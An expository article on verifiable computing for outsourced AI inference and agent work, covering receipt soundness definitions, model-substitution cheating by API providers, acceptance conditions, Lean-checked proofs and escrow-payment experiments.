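# Receipt soundness: cryptographic, statistical and economic ways to verify outsourced AI work

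## What a receipt is and the three ways to call it sound

Verifiable computing is the branch of computer science that studies how to check the result of a computation run on an untrusted machine without redoing the work. In artificial intelligence, the problem arises whenever a client pays a provider to run a task on a model. The provider returns an output with a receipt, which is evidence that the output meets the terms of the task. A receipt scheme is sound if the checker does not accept work that fails those terms. The literature uses "does not accept" in three senses: a cheat has a vanishingly small probability of success, a test has a known error rate, or cheating costs at least a known amount.

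### A client who cannot see which model ran

Suppose a client pays for a reply from Llama-3.1-405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. The client sends a prompt to the provider's application programming interface (API) and receives text. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) points out that nothing in this exchange proves that the advertised model produced the answer.

A provider can save money by running something cheaper than the customer requested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing a 405-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, which needs roughly a sixth of the arithmetic for each word it writes. The provider can also run the right model at lower numerical precision, storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This is called quantization, and it saves memory and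 often time. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes how a provider can shorten the computation by skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, cutting the hidden reasoning, or returning a stored answer to a similar request.

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models a provider that earns r per query for running the contracted model, and r + Δ for running a substitute and escaping any penalty, where Δ is the computing cost saved. *API-TAIL* (2026) models an endpoint (an address at which an API answers) that substitutes on only a random fraction ρ of requests. It treats small ρ as the hard and economically relevant case, since the provider still saves money while most replies stay genuine. Some substitutions may be innocent. Cai and colleagues mention providers that reroute requests to a less busy model when demand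 is high.

Reading the replies closely does not help much. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell the ordinary outputs of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, and accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Audits that compare many answers do better, and suggest that deviations are common. Bruckner cites one by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the reference version. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints run by unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers to chosen questions with the answers of known models. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers.

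Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model supports the suspicion of a swap but does not prove it, and that unstable servers can also spoil answers. A client who has only the text can make only inferences of this kind.

### Why the client does not just run the task again

A client that can check an answer by rerunning the model on the same prompt has little need of the provider. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of the 405-billion-parameter model alone fill about 810 gigabytes of memory, and the client has no access to the weights of a closed model. Gennaro, Gentry and Parno (2009), in *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing*, therefore require that checking take substantially less effort than computing from scratch. Walfish and Blumberg (2015), in *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, allow one alternative. The check may require heavy computation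 if the client could not have run the original computation at all, for instance because it uses data private to the provider.

A client can check outsourced work without redoing all of it, but Walfish and Blumberg point out that each method depends on an assumption. The client can send the same task to several providers and compare results, which works if their failures are uncorrelated, though cloud providers often use similar hardware and software. It can audit a small sample, which works if wrong outputs are fairly frequent. It can also rely on trusted hardware, which works if the hardware is in fact trustworthy.

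The other approach, a short proof sent with the result, goes back to *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* by Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991). They were concerned with mathematical proofs too long for any one person to check, some of them resting on huge computations, and they observed that repeating such a computation might only repeat a systematic error in the implementation. In their setting, a powerful but unreliable Solver rewrites the record of its work in a redundant form, and a tiny, reliable Checker reads a few randomly chosen places in it. The Checker's running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length, so a single reliable PC could monitor many supercomputers. The problem statement must be in an error-correcting code, because a Checker that reads so little would miss a slight change to it.

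In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum applied this theory to delegation. In their protocol, the server does a feasible (polynomial) amount of work, and the client questions it and checks the answers in nearly linear time. Gennaro and colleagues then formalized verifiable computation and gave a protocol in which the worker sends one proof without any questioning. The client's checking time is proportional to the length of the output. However, a one-time preparation takes about as much work as the computation itself, so the scheme saves work only when the client wants the same function computed many times, as a language model user does when sending many prompts to one model. These schemes remained theoretical for years. According to Walfish and Blumberg, the early constructions would have needed thousands of years to generate and check a proof.

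*From Models to Services* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a proof system for language models, can now handle models of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per proof. The party relying on the check can also now be a program. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey markets in which software agents hire one another. The requesting agent locks money in escrow, the provider's agent delivers the work, and a program releases the money once the work is approved. If the approval is wrong, the program pays for bad work that no one has looked at.

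### Two kinds of mistake

Sun and colleagues write T for the task, y for the output and π for the receipt, which is evidence tied to that task, that output and an agreed acceptance condition. The verifier, which may be the client, an auditor or a payment contract, runs a procedure Verify(T, y, π) that returns 1 to accept and 0 to reject. The acceptance condition is a function ψ_T(y) that equals 1 when y satisfies the task and 0 otherwise.

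For the client of the 405-billion-parameter model, T contains the prompt, the exact model, and the rule for choosing each word, including any random numbers the rule uses. T includes the random numbers because language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so one prompt would otherwise have many legitimate replies. Then ψ_T(y) = 1 exactly when the model, run in that way, produces y. If the provider runs the 70-billion-parameter model instead, and it happens to write the same text the larger one would have written, ψ_T(y) is still 1 and the client has received what T describes. The condition also doesn't test whether the reply is true or useful. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) note in *State of the Art Report* that verifiable computing in general tests whether an execution followed a given program, not whether the program was the right one.

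ψ is a fact about the output, which may be expensive or impossible for the client to compute. Verify is something the client can actually run. The two can disagree in either direction.

| | ψ_T(y) = 1: output satisfies the task | ψ_T(y) = 0: output fails the task |
|---|---|---|
| Verify returns 1 | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| Verify returns 0 | false rejection | correct rejection |

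Soundness is a bound on false acceptance. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound and perfectly useless, so a scheme also needs completeness, the assurance that an honest provider with a satisfying output can get an acceptance. Sun and colleagues write this with a deadline τ, a budget B and an availability error ε_b. The honest provider must have a strategy for which

Pr[acceptance by time τ, at a total cost of at most B] ≥ 1 − ε_b

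against every adversary that the scheme's assumptions admit. On this definition a proof that takes a week to generate can violate completeness just as surely as a faulty check does.

The tolerable rate of false rejection depends on the use. *API-TAIL* caps the chance that its audit flags an honest endpoint at 0.10. Song aims for a far stricter limit, with an honest service failing to produce a proof for at most about one reply in a million (2⁻²⁰), though this limit applies to single replies rather than a whole audit.

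An experiment by Sun and colleagues separates the two properties. They ran ERC-8183, a draft standard for job escrow on the Ethereum blockchain, on document-hashing tasks whose results a program can check. When the escrow followed a designated evaluator's decisions, it paid for all 12 bad submissions before the deadline and only 8 of the 16 good ones. With an objective check added, it paid for no bad submissions, but still for only 8 of the good ones, because a silent evaluator could block the rest. Once providers could call the check themselves, the escrow paid for all 16 good submissions.

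### Commitments, traces and limited attackers

A receipt for a model's reply has to refer to the model, which is large and often secret. The model's weights are the billions of numbers fixed by training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the intermediate numbers computed as a particular prompt passes through the layers, and the trace is the record of those numbers. Walfish and Blumberg explain that if the claimed output is wrong, no valid trace leads to it, so a proof that a valid trace exists is a proof that the output is right. Reading the whole trace would take as much work as running the model, so the verifier instead makes random checks on a redundant encoding of it.

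The provider uses commitments to fix its weights and traces. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, commonly 256 bits. If the function is collision-resistant, nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A provider that publishes a hash of its weights combined with a secret random string therefore cannot pass off different weights as the committed ones. The random string stops outsiders from testing guesses about the weights.

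A Merkle tree does the same for data in many pieces. The provider hashes every piece, keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single root hash remains, and publishes that root. To show that one piece belongs under the root, the provider reveals that piece and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For a million pieces, that comes to 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes how these parts usually fit together when the receipt is a zero-knowledge proof, one that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim:

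1. The provider publishes the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights.
2. The client sends a prompt.
3. The provider returns the output with a short proof that the declared model produces it from that prompt.
4. The client checks the proof.

Hash collisions exist because there are more possible inputs than 256-bit strings, so we need to define what an attacker can "feasibly" find. Cryptographers use a security parameter λ, a whole number that sets the size of hashes and keys. A larger λ means more work for everyone and much more for an attacker. A probabilistic polynomial time (PPT) adversary is an attacker that may make random choices and whose running time stays below some fixed power of λ. A probability is negligible if, for every fixed number c, it stays below 1/λᶜ once λ is large enough. For example, 2^(−λ) is negligible, but 1/λ¹⁰ is not. This definition is convenient because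 an attacker who makes polynomially many attempts, each with a negligible chance of success, still has a negligible chance overall.

### Three definitions of soundness

With this vocabulary the three definitions that Sun and colleagues set out take one sentence each.

- Cryptographic soundness: for every PPT adversary that produces a pair (y, π), the probability that Verify(T, y, π) = 1 while ψ_T(y) = 0 is negligible in λ.
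- Statistical soundness: the rate of false acceptance is at most a stated bound, over a stated distribution of tasks and adversaries.
- Economic soundness: every attack in a stated strategy class costs the attacker at least a stated amount.

These give the client different guarantees. Under the cryptographic definition, a provider that cannot break the hash function or the proof system has essentially no chance of getting a false reply accepted, whatever it tries. A statistical claim might be that a provider serving the 8-bit version passes an audit at most 5% of the time, on prompts of a certain kind. That claim may not cover a provider that recognizes audit prompts and sends only those to the genuine model, an evasion Cai and colleagues describe. An economic claim might be that each false acceptance costs the provider at least $1,000 in expectation. This is reassuring when the provider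 saves a few cents by cheating, but much less so when a single false reply could be worth $1 million.

A client learns very little from a bare statement that a receipt is "sound". Sun and colleagues require every such claim to identify its strategy class (the attacks it covers), its trust assumptions, and its evidence process (how the evidence is produced and who examines it). The trust assumptions vary widely by mechanism. A zero-knowledge receipt depends on the proof system and on commitments that nobody can reopen to different data. A receipt from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement of which code it ran, depends on the hardware and its signing keys. An optimistic receipt is accepted unless someone objects within a time window, so it depends on an honest challenger with the money, attention and ability to catch the error. When a person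 or a model judges the work, the receipt depends on that evaluator's accuracy and independence, or on an economic bound for the attacks in question.

Sun and colleagues assessed 12 systems and standards for agent commerce and found that none fully supports receipt soundness. Seven support it in part or under extra assumptions. The other five provide no evidence about ψ_T(y). Three of these are payment protocols that establish who authorized a payment, and two are agent marketplaces that provide registration, messaging or payment channels.

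## The acceptance condition and what a receipt must be tied to

All three definitions of soundness refer to the acceptance condition ψ_T, so a receipt is evidence only that ψ_T was met. Much of the work on verifiable AI establishes only that a certain program ran on a certain input, but a client who pays for a sorted list, a mathematical proof or working software wants to know whether the output meets their requirements.

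### Running the program and satisfying the task

A cryptographic proof always concerns some relation R, a condition that the designers have encoded as arithmetic. The proof convinces the verifier that some hidden data w, such as secret weights and a trace, make R(x, y, w) true for the input x and the output y. To get from there to the task, the client needs a further premise:

if R(x, y, w) = 1 for some w, then ψ_T(y) = 1.

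When the premise holds, a provider can pass off a bad output only by proving a false statement about R, which the proof system makes negligibly likely. Otherwise, some bad outputs have valid proofs, and stronger cryptography will not prevent this. Sun and colleagues hold that proof of execution establishes that the task was satisfied only when the proved relation encodes the agreed acceptance condition. Similarly, with trusted hardware, a processor's signed statement of which code it ran helps the client only if that code tests the output against the task, or if running that code was itself the task.

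The client of the 405-billion-parameter model is in the second position. Its task is "run this model on this prompt", so R and ψ should coincide. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) identifies two obligations that remain even in this case. The first is proof-system soundness, which means that a cheat cannot prove a false statement about the encoded relation. The second is the encoding obligation, which means that the encoded relation must capture the computation people had in mind.

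Lim and Yong's own prototype leaves the encoding obligation partly open. Its check on normalization, a step that rescales the activations inside a model, accepts a range of approximate values, and they have not proved that every value in the range leads to the same output words. Running the checker on honest traces cannot settle this, because a dishonest provider will pick the values that suit it. The prototype also proves the computation of an integer version of the model, which picks the same next word as the original about 85% of the time. Lim and Yong also point out that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name", so a client who wants Llama-2-70B still needs some reason to believe that the committed weights are from that model.

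One can also skip the program and prove ψ directly. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes writing policies, transaction rules and compliance requirements as predicates and compiling them into polynomial equations for a proof system, without simulating any machine. The client then doesn't need to know how the provider's agent works. But somebody has to write the predicate, and how well they can do so varies widely from task to task.

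### A list that is in order and still wrong

Even for a task as simple as sorting, the obvious acceptance condition can accept wrong outputs. Sun and colleagues use a task with the input (3,1,1,2), for which the right output is (1,1,2,3). If the parties require only that each element be at least as large as the one before it, an output with an added element, such as (1,1,2,3,3), passes, and so does the empty list.

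The missing requirement is that every value must occur in the output exactly as often as in the input (multiplicity). The table compares the two conditions.

| Output for input (3,1,1,2) | Order alone | Order and multiplicity |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,2,3) | accept | accept |
| (1,1,2,3,3) | accept | reject |
| (1,2,3) | accept | reject |
| (3,1,1,2) | reject | reject |

A proof of execution would not fix the weaker condition. A sorting program with a bug that drops repeated values would return (1,2,3) on this input, and the provider could give a valid proof that the program ran and returned that output. A provider that guessed (1,1,2,3) without running anything would still have satisfied the task.

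The multiplicity condition depends on the input as well as the output, so the verifier must know which input the client meant. Otherwise the provider could sort a shorter list and pass. Sun and colleagues have the parties commit to the input beforehand. They also ran their payment workflow on all 364 lists of up to five entries drawn from −1, 0 and 1. In these checks, the repaired workflow paid for every good output and rejected every bad one. The unrepaired version's failures followed the same pattern whatever the list, so the fault lay in how it handled acceptance and payment rather than in the sorting.

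### Machine-checked mathematics

Anyone can state the acceptance condition for sorting in one line. For mathematical proofs, a referee traditionally reads the argument and forms an opinion. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, replaces most of this with a program. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describes its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The task is a formal statement, the output is code, and ψ_T(y) = 1 exactly when the code proves the statement, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

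In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern the distribution of the prime numbers. It states that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which is too much for any human to digest, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

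A day later the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, certified the proof as correct. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints, lists four criteria:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that very statement.
4. The proof is valid.

Programs can settle the last three. The third is easy to overlook. A library this large could define an easier proposition and give it the famous name. To rule this out, the community wrote a file that isolates the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. For the fourth, several checkers processed an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source could not reach them. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the mathematician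 Andrew Sutherland confirmed that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no unproved assumption is hidden among the 175,187 modules.

Using several checkers protects against a bug in any one of them. In July 2026 the verification expert Ramana Kumar posted an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd n with 3n + 1. IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) reports that Kumar then found that the same method made Lean accept the proposition False. The kernel was skipping a check on certain type parameters. The Lean team released a fixed version, 4.32.2, on the day it received the report. A receipt saying that Lean accepted a proof is therefore incomplete without the version of Lean. The Riemann proof was checked by programs written in different programming languages,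 which are unlikely to share a bug. Two of them also come with a formal argument, based on set theory, that they accept no invalid proof.

That leaves the first criterion, whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, which people have to check by reading the statement. A mistake in it can make it trivial to prove. For example, the series for the zeta function, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, converges only where the real part of s exceeds 1, and the function has no zeros there. A version of the hypothesis carelessly restricted to that region would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept its proof. For the real hypothesis the risk is small, because the statement is short and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that formalized it.

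Most formal statements get much less attention. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists common errors in translating a problem into Lean, such as omitting a hypothesis or using the natural numbers where the problem meant the integers. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 fixes for such errors by October 2026, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). The dataset's creators formalized 50 theorems from the journal by hand, reviewed them, and then ran AI audits on each. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. For another 7 theorems, the journal papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

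AI review can also miss errors. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes an AI-assisted project in statistical learning theory in which three wrong statements survived repeated rounds of the AI's self-review. When the agent could not prove them, it kept restructuring its proofs instead of questioning the statements, until a human found counterexamples. The audits of the journal theorems went better, perhaps because the models were examining someone else's work.

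These errors can hurt the client or the provider. If a formal statement is too weak, the provider can satisfy it without doing what the client wanted, which damages soundness. A false statement damages completeness because no honest provider can prove it.

A compiled file can mislead in a more basic way. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets an author leave a gap in a proof. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) warns that a project can compile even though its central theorem depends indirectly on a `sorry`, or is weaker than the theorem in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI released its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as a paper with a Lean proof, and that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution. If he is right, a client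 who had paid for a proof would have one, but could not use the Lean file as a receipt for the paper's correctness.

### Tests and matters of judgment

Most commissioned software has no formal specification. The client writes tests, and the working condition becomes "the program passes these tests". This is a proxy, and its quality depends on which inputs the tests include. The buggy sorting program above passes any number of tests that contain no repeated values.

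Random testing does somewhat better, but it often misses rare faults. If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, it passes k independent random tests with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 100 tests about 37% of the time, and one that is wrong on 0.1% passes about 90% of the time. These figures assume that the faults are accidental. A provider that can see the tests in advance can write a program that handles only those inputs and is certain to pass.

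Where somebody can write the specification, proof removes this weakness because it also covers the untested inputs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression library, from C into Lean. The converted version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. Humans are still responsible for the specification, as they were for the Riemann hypothesis.

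For much paid work, such as a summary or a design, nobody can write ψ as a program. Sun and colleagues call these subjective tasks and rely on an evaluator. People then have to choose the acceptance condition, and small choices have large effects. One of their experiments used 120 answers that people had scored for helpfulness from 0 to 4, with 24 answers at each score. Counting a score of 3 or more as acceptable made 48 answers acceptable and 72 unacceptable. A cutoff of 2 would have reversed those numbers. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the cutoff as a working reference. A contract would need its own acceptance condition and a way to resolve disputes over borderline scores.

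### Proof-carrying output

Tax and traffic rules are less precise than the definition of a sorted list but more precise than standards of taste. People argue over them in court, but large parts are precise enough for a program to apply. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) build receipts for such rules, which they call proof-carrying output. This extends proof-carrying code, a 1997 scheme in which the untrusted author of a program supplies a proof that the program obeys the user's safety policy. In the newer scheme, an AI system supplies a proof about each answer.

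A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a predicate φ over signed inputs x and an AI output y. The predicate is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always determine whether it holds. The pair (x, y) is φ-compliant if and only if φ(x, y) = 1. For a tax return, x would be the taxpayer's signed documents and selections, y would be the computed tax, and φ would check whether y follows from x under the published rule.

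The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The AI system returns an answer together with a machine-checkable proof of φ-compliance.
2. The person or organization that intends to act on the answer runs independent proof validators.
3. Before acting, it commits to the query, the specification, the output, the validator's version, a timestamp and the proof, and puts the commitment on an append-only ledger, a record to which people can add but from which they cannot delete.
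4. It acts, and reveals the proof only if an auditor asks.

The commitment hides its contents until the audit and prevents anyone from replacing them. The timestamp shows that the proof existed before the action, so nobody can make one up after an accident. Avni and colleagues see this accountability as their main contribution, since neither an AI's answer nor a formal proof provides it on its own. They implemented three cases: tax computation, the compliance of autonomous vehicles, and transparency about recommendations.

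The paper states several limits. The predicate must fit either first-order logic with bounded quantification (statements about "all" or "some" members of finite collections) or a logic for signals over a finite stretch of time, which suits a moving car. The method does not cover free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs or the correctness of the specification. If an employer's signed statement understates a salary, the AI can compute the wrong tax and attach a valid proof. Proof-carrying output therefore gives strong evidence that φ(x, y) = 1, but the authority and the client still have to make sure that φ is the ψ they wanted and that x is true.

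### What the receipt must be tied to

A valid proof is no use to the client if it belongs to a different job. Sun and colleagues represent each guarantee as a record with ten fields. Three identify the property claimed, its subject and the party that produced the guarantee. The other seven provide most of the protection against swaps and misunderstandings.

| Field | What it fixes | What can go wrong without it |
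|---|---|---|
| Task | the request and its input | the provider reuses a receipt from an easier job |
| Output | the exact result, usually by its hash | the provider replaces the file after approval |
| Condition | the rule ψ | a pass on order alone counts as a pass on sorting |
| Evidence | the proof, attestation or verdict itself | nobody can re-examine the decision |
| Assumptions | whom or what the client must trust | the client depends on a party it would have refused |
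| Validity period | when the receipt counts | an old approval releases a new payment |
| Bound | an error probability, a cost or a time, with its units | the client takes a 5% error rate for near certainty |

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how to do some of this for zero-knowledge audits of AI systems. The provider hashes the whole bundle that defines the computation, including the compiled circuit, the weights and any lookup tables. The hash is a public input to every later proof, so a proof about a different bundle fails the check. The approved test inputs go into a Merkle tree with a published root, and the provider must show that the input to each audited run is in that tree. In the paper's example, a financial-risk model, the inputs come from a dataset that a regulator has validated, and the provider cannot substitute an easier dataset.

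The payment contract has to check these fields when it pays. In one simulation by Sun and colleagues, a receipt valid until time 16 arrives over a slow connection at exactly 16, and the contract attempts the payment at 17. A contract that had checked the expiry time only on arrival would pay on an expired receipt.

Strict checks can also leave good work without valid acceptance. In the same simulations, the provider could ask for a fresh objective check if the evaluator rejected good work or failed to answer. It could not do so if the evaluator approved the work but produced a defective receipt, such as one that named the wrong task or had expired. The contract correctly refused these receipts, and 5 of 11 conforming cases went without usable acceptance. Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need a way to get a replacement after any failed check.

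The provider's signature supplies none of this binding. A digital signature establishes that the holder of a particular key signed particular bytes, which the holder cannot plausibly deny later. A dishonest provider can sign a wrong answer as easily as a right one, so the signature has a soundness error of 1 as a receipt for ψ. This means that a provider who wants a false output accepted succeeds every time. Signing the sentence "I ran the 405-billion-parameter model" does not reduce the error, because the sentence is only another claim by the same party. The signature is useful afterwards, when somebody has shown by other means that the work was bad and needs to establish who delivered it.

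Records now in use often lack the fields that would tie them to a specific job and its output. ERC-8004 is a draft Ethereum standard for registering AI agents and publishing feedback about them. Sun and colleagues looked at the first 10,000 identities and found 980 feedback records. They could retrieve the contents of 223 and parse 219. For 198 of the retrieved documents, the contents matched the hash on the blockchain, which shows that nobody had altered the text but not that its claims about the work were true. None of the 219 parsed documents had a task or job identifier in any of the fields they searched. Two had links to confirmed payments, but neither contained a commitment to the output.

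### One record, two possible histories

Sun and colleagues turn this observation into a short impossibility argument. ERC-8183, the draft standard for job escrow, lets a provider submit a reference to its work. The reference need not depend on the work's content and could be an ordinary link. Suppose the link leads to a good report in one case and a page of nonsense in another. In both cases, the provider submits the same link, the evaluator approves, and the contract pays, so the ledger holds the same transcript.

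The two histories produce the same transcript, so any method that judges the approval from the transcript alone must return the same verdict in both, and that verdict is wrong in one of them. This holds whenever the rules permit both histories, even with better statistics or a more skilled auditor.

The argument applies unless the record differs when the work differs. Recording a hash of the report instead of a link partly achieves this, since the nonsense would have a different hash, but somebody must still keep the report and be able to evaluate ψ on it. Sun and colleagues therefore ask for a content-addressed proof, one tied to the work by its hash, that a verifier checks against a declared condition. This rules out the double history only for that condition. If the parties declared only that the list must be sorted, a sorted list with an extra element still passes.

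### What an escrow pays for

The escrow tests from the first section show how these distinctions affect payment. Sun and colleagues used four documents of roughly 6 to 42 kilobytes and tested each in seven cases before the deadline. Three cases involve bad work: an incorrect hash, a mismatched input and a replaced submission. In the other four, the work is good, and the evaluator approves it, approves it twice, rejects it or stays silent. Three more cases per document cover the period around and after the deadline.

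| Who controls acceptance | Bad work paid | Good work paid | Late cases paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator's address | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| An objective check that only the operator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| An objective check that the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

The objective check recomputes the hash, so the operator can no longer approve a wrong answer or reject a right one, but it can still decline to start the check. The second and third rows use the same ψ and differ only in who may invoke it. A provider that can start the check must still do so before the client is refunded, because a refund permanently closes the job.

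Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. An ordinary approval used 81,523 units, while the objective check used between 247,870 and 1,702,640, or 3 to 21 times as much, partly because verifying a hash means computing it again. Sorting is easier to verify, because the verifier can count elements and compare neighbours without sorting anything.

A second experiment used language models as the provider. Eight models, from the small Qwen3.5 4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, each used software tools to hash eight documents or pairs of documents, and the tools returned the right result in all 64 attempts. Sun and colleagues then replayed the answers under four conditions, with the following numbers of payments out of 64.

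| Condition | Evaluator's address controls acceptance | Provider can start an objective check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing altered | 64 | 64 |
| Input evidence altered | 64 | 0 |
| Output hash replaced | 64 | 0 |
| Operator silent | 0 | 64 |

The 64s in the first column show that the escrow's own rules do not tie an approval to the input or the output, so the contract has no other safeguard if an evaluator is careless or corrupt. With the objective check, the approval has to match both the input and the output. The 64s do not measure how often real evaluators make mistakes, because the experimenters supplied the approvals that the escrow acted on.

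The table also depends on a lenient reading of the models' answers. Every model had the correct hash, but only 55 of the 64 answers were usable under the strict submission format. The other nine (all eight from Qwen3.5 4B and one from Qwen3.6 Plus) would have earned nothing under that format. Sun and colleagues recovered them with a rule that extracts the hash from the surrounding text without changing it.

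## Cryptographic soundness

Cryptographic soundness is the strongest of the three guarantees, and it depends on a long chain of mathematics and software. In symbols, the definition given earlier requires that, for every PPT adversary producing (y, π),

Pr[Verify(T, y, π) = 1 and ψ_T(y) = 0] ≤ negl(λ),

where negl(λ) is a negligible function.

### Reading the definition

Cryptographic soundness covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. In *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, Walfish and Blumberg contrast this with spam detection, where defenders try to describe bad messages. Verifiable computing specifies correct behaviour and makes anything else fail the check, so nobody has to list the ways a provider might cheat.

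The adversary also chooses y, and can do so after seeing the task, the public parameters and the hash function. Cryptographers call soundness against such an adversary adaptive soundness. A weaker, non-adaptive definition fixes the false output first and requires only that the adversary be unable to prove that one. The difference matters because a cheating provider rarely needs a particular false output. If it runs a small model to save money, it can return whichever wrong reply is easiest to prove.

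The probability ranges over the random choices of the verifier, the adversary and whoever generates the public parameters. Tasks and outputs are not random here, so the bound holds even for the worst task. The bound limits how often an attempt to pass off a false output succeeds, not the share of accepted outputs that are false. If a scheme has an error of 1% and only cheaters use it, 1% of attempts succeed and every accepted output is false.

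"Negligible" describes what happens as λ grows, but a deployed system has one fixed λ. Engineers therefore measure security in bits. At k bits, an attacker needs about 2ᵏ steps for a good chance of success. An attacker making 10¹⁵ attempts per second would need about 38 years to make 2⁸⁰ attempts and 40 million years to make 2¹⁰⁰. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, sets a target of 128 bits for proof systems meant to secure the Ethereum blockchain, because standards bodies recommend that level.

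### Proofs, arguments and knowledge

Cryptographers call a protocol a proof if it is sound even against a provider with unlimited computing power, who could cheat successfully only by getting lucky with the verifier's random choices. They call it an argument if it is sound only against probabilistic polynomial-time (PPT) adversaries. Practical receipts are nearly always arguments because they use short commitments, which a provider with unlimited computing power could break by finding hash collisions.

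Either kind of soundness stops the provider from proving false statements, but a true statement can still be uninformative. Suppose the provider proves that some weights exist for which the model turns the client's prompt into the reply y. A large model is so flexible that, for practically any y, some choice of weights would produce it from this one prompt. The statement is therefore true for practically every reply, including one from the cheap substitute model.

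The statement being proved has to refer to particular weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a proof system for language models, writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where F is the exact computation, W the weights under a public commitment, x the prompt, and r a sampling seed that the provider did not choose. For an open model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published file.

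Proving that suitable weights exist is not enough. There are vastly more ways to set 405 billion parameters than there are 256-bit hashes, so many other settings share the hash of the genuine weights, and some of them probably produce the false reply. The client needs evidence that the provider actually holds weights that fit, which requires knowledge soundness. A system is knowledge-sound if, for every efficient provider that convinces the verifier with noticeable probability, there is an efficient algorithm, called an extractor, that can run and rewind the provider's program to recover a witness w with R(x, y, w) = 1. If a provider could prove a false reply, the extractor would recover weights that differ from the committed ones but have the same hash. No efficient adversary can feasibly find such a collision.

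### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check it in the 1970s. The check uses a finite field F with |F| elements, such as the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 with arithmetic modulo a prime p.

The provider claims that AB = C for three n × n matrices. The client picks a vector r with random entries from F and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. This takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² multiplications, while computing AB the ordinary way takes n³. For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

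For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The provider returns a C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The client works modulo 257 and draws r = (3, 2):

1. Br = (5·3 + 6·2, 7·3 + 8·2) = (27, 37)
2. A(Br) = (27 + 2·37, 3·27 + 4·37) = (101, 229)
3. Cr = (19·3 + 22·2, 43·3 + 51·2) = (101, 231)

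The second entries differ, so the client rejects C. For any r = (r₁, r₂), the two sides differ by r₂, so this wrong answer passes only when r₂ = 0, which happens with probability 1/257.

The same bound holds for any wrong C. AB − C then has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. Once the client has drawn every entry of r except the j-th, only one value of that entry can make row i times r equal zero. The client therefore accepts a wrong C with probability at most 1/|F| per trial, and k independent trials reduce this bound to 1/|F|ᵏ.

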